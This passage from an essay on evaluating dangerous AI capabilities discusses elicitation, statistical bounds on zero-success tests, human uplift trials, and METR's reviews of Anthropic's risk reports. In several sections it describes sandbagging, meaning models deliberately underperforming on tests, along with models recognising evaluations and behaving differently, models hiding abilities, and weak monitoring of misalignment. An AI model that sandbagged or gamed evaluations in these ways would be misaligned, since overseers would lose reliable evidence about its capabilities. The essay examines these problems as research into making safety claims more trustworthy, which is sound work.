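STREAM could include the paired test used in translation evaluation. Model reports often compare a new model with an earlier one on the same questions, and the two models' separate confidence intervals can overlap even when the new model is consistently better. A paired bootstrap would detect many of these differences. Translation researchers could adopt STREAM's criterion on elicitation, because most WMT entries are now built on language models whose output depends on the prompt.

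### What developers can reasonably withhold

Publishing everything is much safer for a translation system than for a model that might help someone make a weapon. A detailed question about altering a pathogen can itself be dangerous, as can a description of how testers got past a model's safeguards. Published questions may also end up in the training data of later models. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since a good elicitation method could help their competitors.

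These reasons don't justify most of the gaps. A confidence interval, the number of questions or the level of agreement between graders gives an attacker almost nothing beyond the score. Leaving out the margin of error also doesn't prevent the attention that a high score might draw to a useful model. Reports can usually include example questions too. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends including one with hazardous details, such as the name of a virus, removed. Publishing a single question also carries little risk of contamination.

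Elicitation is harder, because the details outsiders need to judge a test may also help attackers or competitors. STREAM lets developers omit sensitive details if they share them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. This is a sensible compromise, but outsiders still can't repeat the test. They have to trust that the independent party saw enough and was free to criticise. The statement is much more useful if the party specifies what it examined, how long it had and whether it reran any tests.

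It also helps if the independent party can publish for itself, because when only the company publishes, it can choose which parts of an outside assessment to quote. When disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's to prevent people from taking its findings out of context. It also issues corrections when it finds errors.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding the setup when a company uses the result to promote its model. The company can keep its best setup private, but it should then say so and publish a score from the standard setup next to its own.

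## Claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Developers of translation systems want high scores, so the flaws that survive in their tests tend to make systems look better than they are. If Tencent had prompted its translation model badly, the model would have dropped in the rankings and the team would have looked for the cause. But a company that hopes to release a model wants low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, so if bad prompting lowers the model's score on a weapons test, the company is reassured and has little reason to look further.

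Some problems, such as contamination, therefore matter less here than in translation evaluation. Contamination usually raises a score, so a model that fails questions from its own training data would probably fail new ones too. But a small sample, a short test or clumsy prompting makes it easier to conclude that the model lacks the capability.

Translation customers mostly care about average quality, but one working attack can do great harm even after a thousand failed ones. Evaluators often have to keep test questions about weapons private, so outsiders can't check their results the way they can check WMT's. Today's models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, whereas a translation system of 2018 couldn't tell a test sentence from a customer's.

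### The rule-out argument

Testers who want to rule out a capability usually start from a set of failures on proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that stand in for the harmful activity. The failures support a rule-out claim only if four premises are true:

1. The proxy tasks are easier than the harmful activity.
2. Elicitation was adequate, so the scores are close to the best that the users in the claim could get.
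3. The model did not underperform, meaning that it did not do worse in the test than it would in use.
4. The result still holds with the tools and settings that people will use later.

Suppose each of the four premises has a 10% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is then 34% if the premises are independent, and up to 40% if they are not. The model might still lack the capability, but the test would be a poor reason to think so.

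### Easier tasks

"Easier" has to mean that anyone who can carry out the harmful activity can also do the proxy task. Testers can gather evidence for this by giving the task to people. If almost every trained technician can do the task, and the harmful activity depends on the same skill, a model that fails the task probably can't carry out the activity.

A high score on the *Virology Capabilities Test* is a reason for concern, but the test is too hard for a low score to be more than weak evidence of safety. Even the experts got most of its questions wrong, so a model that scored 15% might still know enough to help a novice.

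The main objection is that tasks easy for people can be hard for models. A model might fail a simple laboratory question because it misreads a photograph that a user could have described in words. A model can also help with an activity it can't complete. If a novice is stuck on one step out of ten, a model that fails the other nine may still help with that one. Testers should therefore score each step as well as the whole task.

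A strong model's limits are also hard to find, because it passes the easy tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tried had failed, and METR could not set a limit without developing more hard tasks. METR did see the model misinterpret complicated instructions and, in an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success.

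METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that take several weeks. It added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. The conclusion was a reasonable judgment based on the model's mistakes and the trend in earlier models, but METR had no test result that established it.

### Adequate elicitation

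McCaslin and colleagues point out that a low score can result from poor elicitation or from safeguards that testers did not try hard enough to bypass. A low score with safeguards on is evidence that the safeguards work, but much weaker evidence about what the model could do for a user who bypassed them.

A record of how scores changed with effort is the best evidence of adequate elicitation. Suppose a model completes 2% of the tasks after testers have spent an hour on its prompts and tools, 9% after ten hours and 20% after a hundred. More work would probably raise the score further. Scores of 2%, 3% and 3% would be better evidence that the testers had come close to the model's limit. Testers should also try the same setup on harmless tasks that the model has completed before. If the model now fails those too, the setup is probably at fault.

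Scores that level off with one approach may rise again with another, which users will have much longer than the testers to find. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran only a few tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. This was sensible, since Anthropic had far more experience with the model, but any weakness in Anthropic's elicitation would carry over into METR's assessment. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

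Testers can't try every approach, and how much effort is enough depends on the claim. Ruling out that a model could help an amateur with a few weeks to spare takes less elicitation than ruling out that it could help a well-funded laboratory.

### Underperformance and evaluation awareness

Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". The term need not imply a humanlike motive, because training can leave a model with a tendency to perform below its ability on certain tests. A model may also do badly for ordinary reasons, such as having been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

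Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It makes underperformance harder to find, because a model could underperform when it recognises a test and perform normally otherwise. But a model can also recognise a test and still do as well as it can, so evaluation awareness does not prove underperformance.

Testers mostly check that a model's scores are consistent with its results on related harmless tasks and with the results of similar models, and that the records of its work contain real attempts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, or how well test results carry over to other settings. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who search for bad behaviour.

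Even so, a model that hid an ability well would leave much the same record as one that lacked it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR (2026) had already raised evaluation awareness in its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, where its main disagreement was that such awareness might weaken the evidence from Anthropic's alignment tests.

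A common and plausible reply is that a weak model could not underperform consistently across many tests without leaving traces. But this argument is circular if the only evidence that the model is weak comes from those tests. Testers need other evidence of weakness, such as the model's small size or the known limits of a very similar model.

### Later tools and settings

Users may later connect the model to better search tools or specialist software, or run it many more times as computing gets cheaper. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), people can also train it further, and the company can't withdraw the release. A claim that such a model lacks a dangerous capability has to allow for changes the company will never see.

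Testers can add the tools they expect to appear soon and measure how much the scores rise. The further a model still falls below the level of concern, the more it can improve later without reaching that level.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic intended its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to cover future models within a specified scope. This avoids repeating the whole assessment for every minor update, but someone has to check that each new model is within the scope.

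The main objection is that abilities can improve abruptly, so past trends may not give enough warning. Anthropic accepts in its August report that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger. ALPAC put no time limit on its verdict on machine translation, so people could go on quoting it long after the technology had changed.

### No success in 60 attempts

When a model fails every task, testers can calculate the highest success rate reasonably compatible with the failures. If the chance of success is p, the chance of failing n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

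| Independent attempts, all of them failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39.3% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For 60 independent attempts, the bound is about 4.9%. But suppose the testers made ten attempts at each of six tasks, and the model nearly always gets the same result when it repeats a task. The repeats then add almost no information, so the testers effectively have only six independent observations and can say only that the model would succeed on fewer than about 39% of such tasks. A reader who sees just "0 out of 60" can't tell which bound applies.

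Testing 60 different tasks once each tells us more about the whole range of tasks than testing six tasks ten times each. Repetition is useful for finding out whether a model occasionally succeeds on a particular task. Ten independent failures on a single task give an upper bound of about 26% on the model's success rate for that task.

These bounds hold only if the testers drew the tasks at random, and independently of one another, from the population in the claim. The tasks don't all have to be equally hard, because the bound applies to the average success rate across the population. The test conditions must also match those in the claim, and the graders must recognise every success. If the graders miss half of the successes, the bound of 4.9% rises to 9.7%.

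Testers usually write the tasks themselves or choose ones that are easy to grade. The formula can't correct for that, so the bound covers only tasks like those. It also doesn't account for weak elicitation or underperformance, so the real uncertainty is larger than calculated.

Even a bound of 4.9% may be too high to be reassuring. If the true success rate were that high, another 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. How much this matters depends on how much time and money an attempt takes and whether the user can recognise a success. The same bound is usually more worrying in cybersecurity than in biology. An attacker may be able to run a program against a server thousands of times and see at once when it gets in, while a biology experiment can take weeks and a novice may not realise that a plan is flawed.

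### Knowledge tests and trials with novices

Multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge are cheap and easy to repeat, but they measure what the model can answer rather than what a person can do with its help. In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare how well the two groups do. Recent results from the two methods suggest different conclusions.

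| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 and expert virologists on troubleshooting questions | 43.8% for o3, 22.1% for the experts |
| Novices with and without language models on biology tasks at a computer | Over 17% with models, about 5% without |
| Novices with and without language models in a physical laboratory | No improvement in the main outcome, with few successes in either group |

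The computer tasks come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which the comparison group had ordinary internet access. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). These figures are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct answer; accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models.

The benefit varied widely between tests. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with a model and 0.167 without. On the Long-Form Virology benchmark, novices with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, which is no clear difference. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything they could from the models. The trial may therefore understate what more skilled users, or the same novices with practice, could achieve.

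*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Novices performed a series of tasks modelled on a standard virology technique. Those with language models were no more likely than those without to complete the main sequence, which the researchers had specified in advance, but they needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells successfully. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

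This is good evidence that a high score on a knowledge test can exaggerate how much a model helps in a laboratory, but so few people succeeded that it is not strong evidence that the models gave no help. If five of 80 people in each group had completed the sequence, a 95% interval for the ratio of the success rates would run from about 0.3 to 3.3, so the models might have tripled the success rate or cut it by two thirds. Concluding that they made no difference would repeat the mistake in Microsoft's parity claim.

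To rule out dangerous help from a model, researchers would need enough participants to show that any increase in success was too small to matter. This can take hundreds or thousands of people when success is rare. Trials of shorter stages of the activity need fewer participants because success is more common, but researchers then have to justify drawing conclusions about the whole activity from those stages.

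The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show what later ones can do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a critic that "concerning results in bio uplift trials" were one reason for the company's strong biological safeguards (reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). To compare those results with the laboratory trial's, outsiders would need to know which models and tasks Anthropic used and how many people succeeded.

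### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic's case includes the rule-out claim that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.

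In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. Their main reason was that the models had limited capabilities, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough.

METR's reviewers were much more critical of the case Anthropic had made. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had seen the internal version, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

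Reviewers can consistently accept the conclusion and reject the argument for it. A smoke alarm with a flat battery stays silent, which is correct on most days, but nobody should rely on it. The reviewers' main reason for agreeing will also weaken as models become more capable, so their agreement about the July models offers little reassurance about the following year's models.

The structure of Anthropic's argument raises a similar problem. The report concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It cites four lines of evidence and says that each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Two of the four, Anthropic's alignment tests and its experience with earlier models, could both be misleading if models often recognise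 tests.

METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and did not alter its conclusions.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the October criticisms. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". That access could remedy the thin evidence behind the October review, but the announcement wasn't a response to the review's findings.

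METR had more access for its next assessment, which concerned AI that automates research. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was "very low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

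METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so more access did not mean that the public saw more. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. Much of that material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so outsiders who saw it might have reached different conclusions.

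Anthropic responded to this assessment. On 4 December, White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, told the chair of a British parliamentary committee that the company broadly agreed with the conclusions. White defended the redactions, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that they make METR's work hard for others to verify. Readers do have to rely on METR's judgment, so it is very important that METR could say what was missing.

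### Rewriting a rule-out claim

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. The claim "Our model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon" shows the problem. It covers every kind of help, every novice and every future use, and it is not tied to a particular test.

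Suppose the company behind that sentence makes a small model for phones and has tested it carefully. Using the parts of a scoped claim, it could write:

"In October 2026 we tested version 1.2 of our phone model, without safeguards and with web search, on 60 planning and troubleshooting tasks in biology. We drew them at random from a private list of 400 tasks that recent biology graduates usually complete. Two specialists spent up to eight hours on each task improving the prompts, and the model's partial scores stopped rising after three hours. It completed none of the tasks, so our 95% upper confidence bound on the share of the list it can complete under these conditions is 5%. We found no sign of underperformance but cannot rule it out. We have not run a trial with people, but we judge that this version is unlikely to give a novice much more help with planning than a web search would. We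 did not test practical laboratory work. This claim expires on 30 April 2027, or sooner if we change the model, give it new tools or publish its weights, or if anyone gets it to complete a task on the list."

The company's judgment about novices goes beyond the test result, but readers can see the limits of the evidence. They can ask for a trial with people or question whether eight hours was enough.

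The claim needs a fixed expiry date because users may find better ways to prompt the model without telling the company. A single success on a task would be reason enough to test again, because it would show that the specialists had missed something, even though it would not prove that the model can complete more than 5% of the list. An expired claim means that the company can no longer rule the capability out, not that the model is dangerous. Until the company has new results, it should apply the protections it uses for models in that position.
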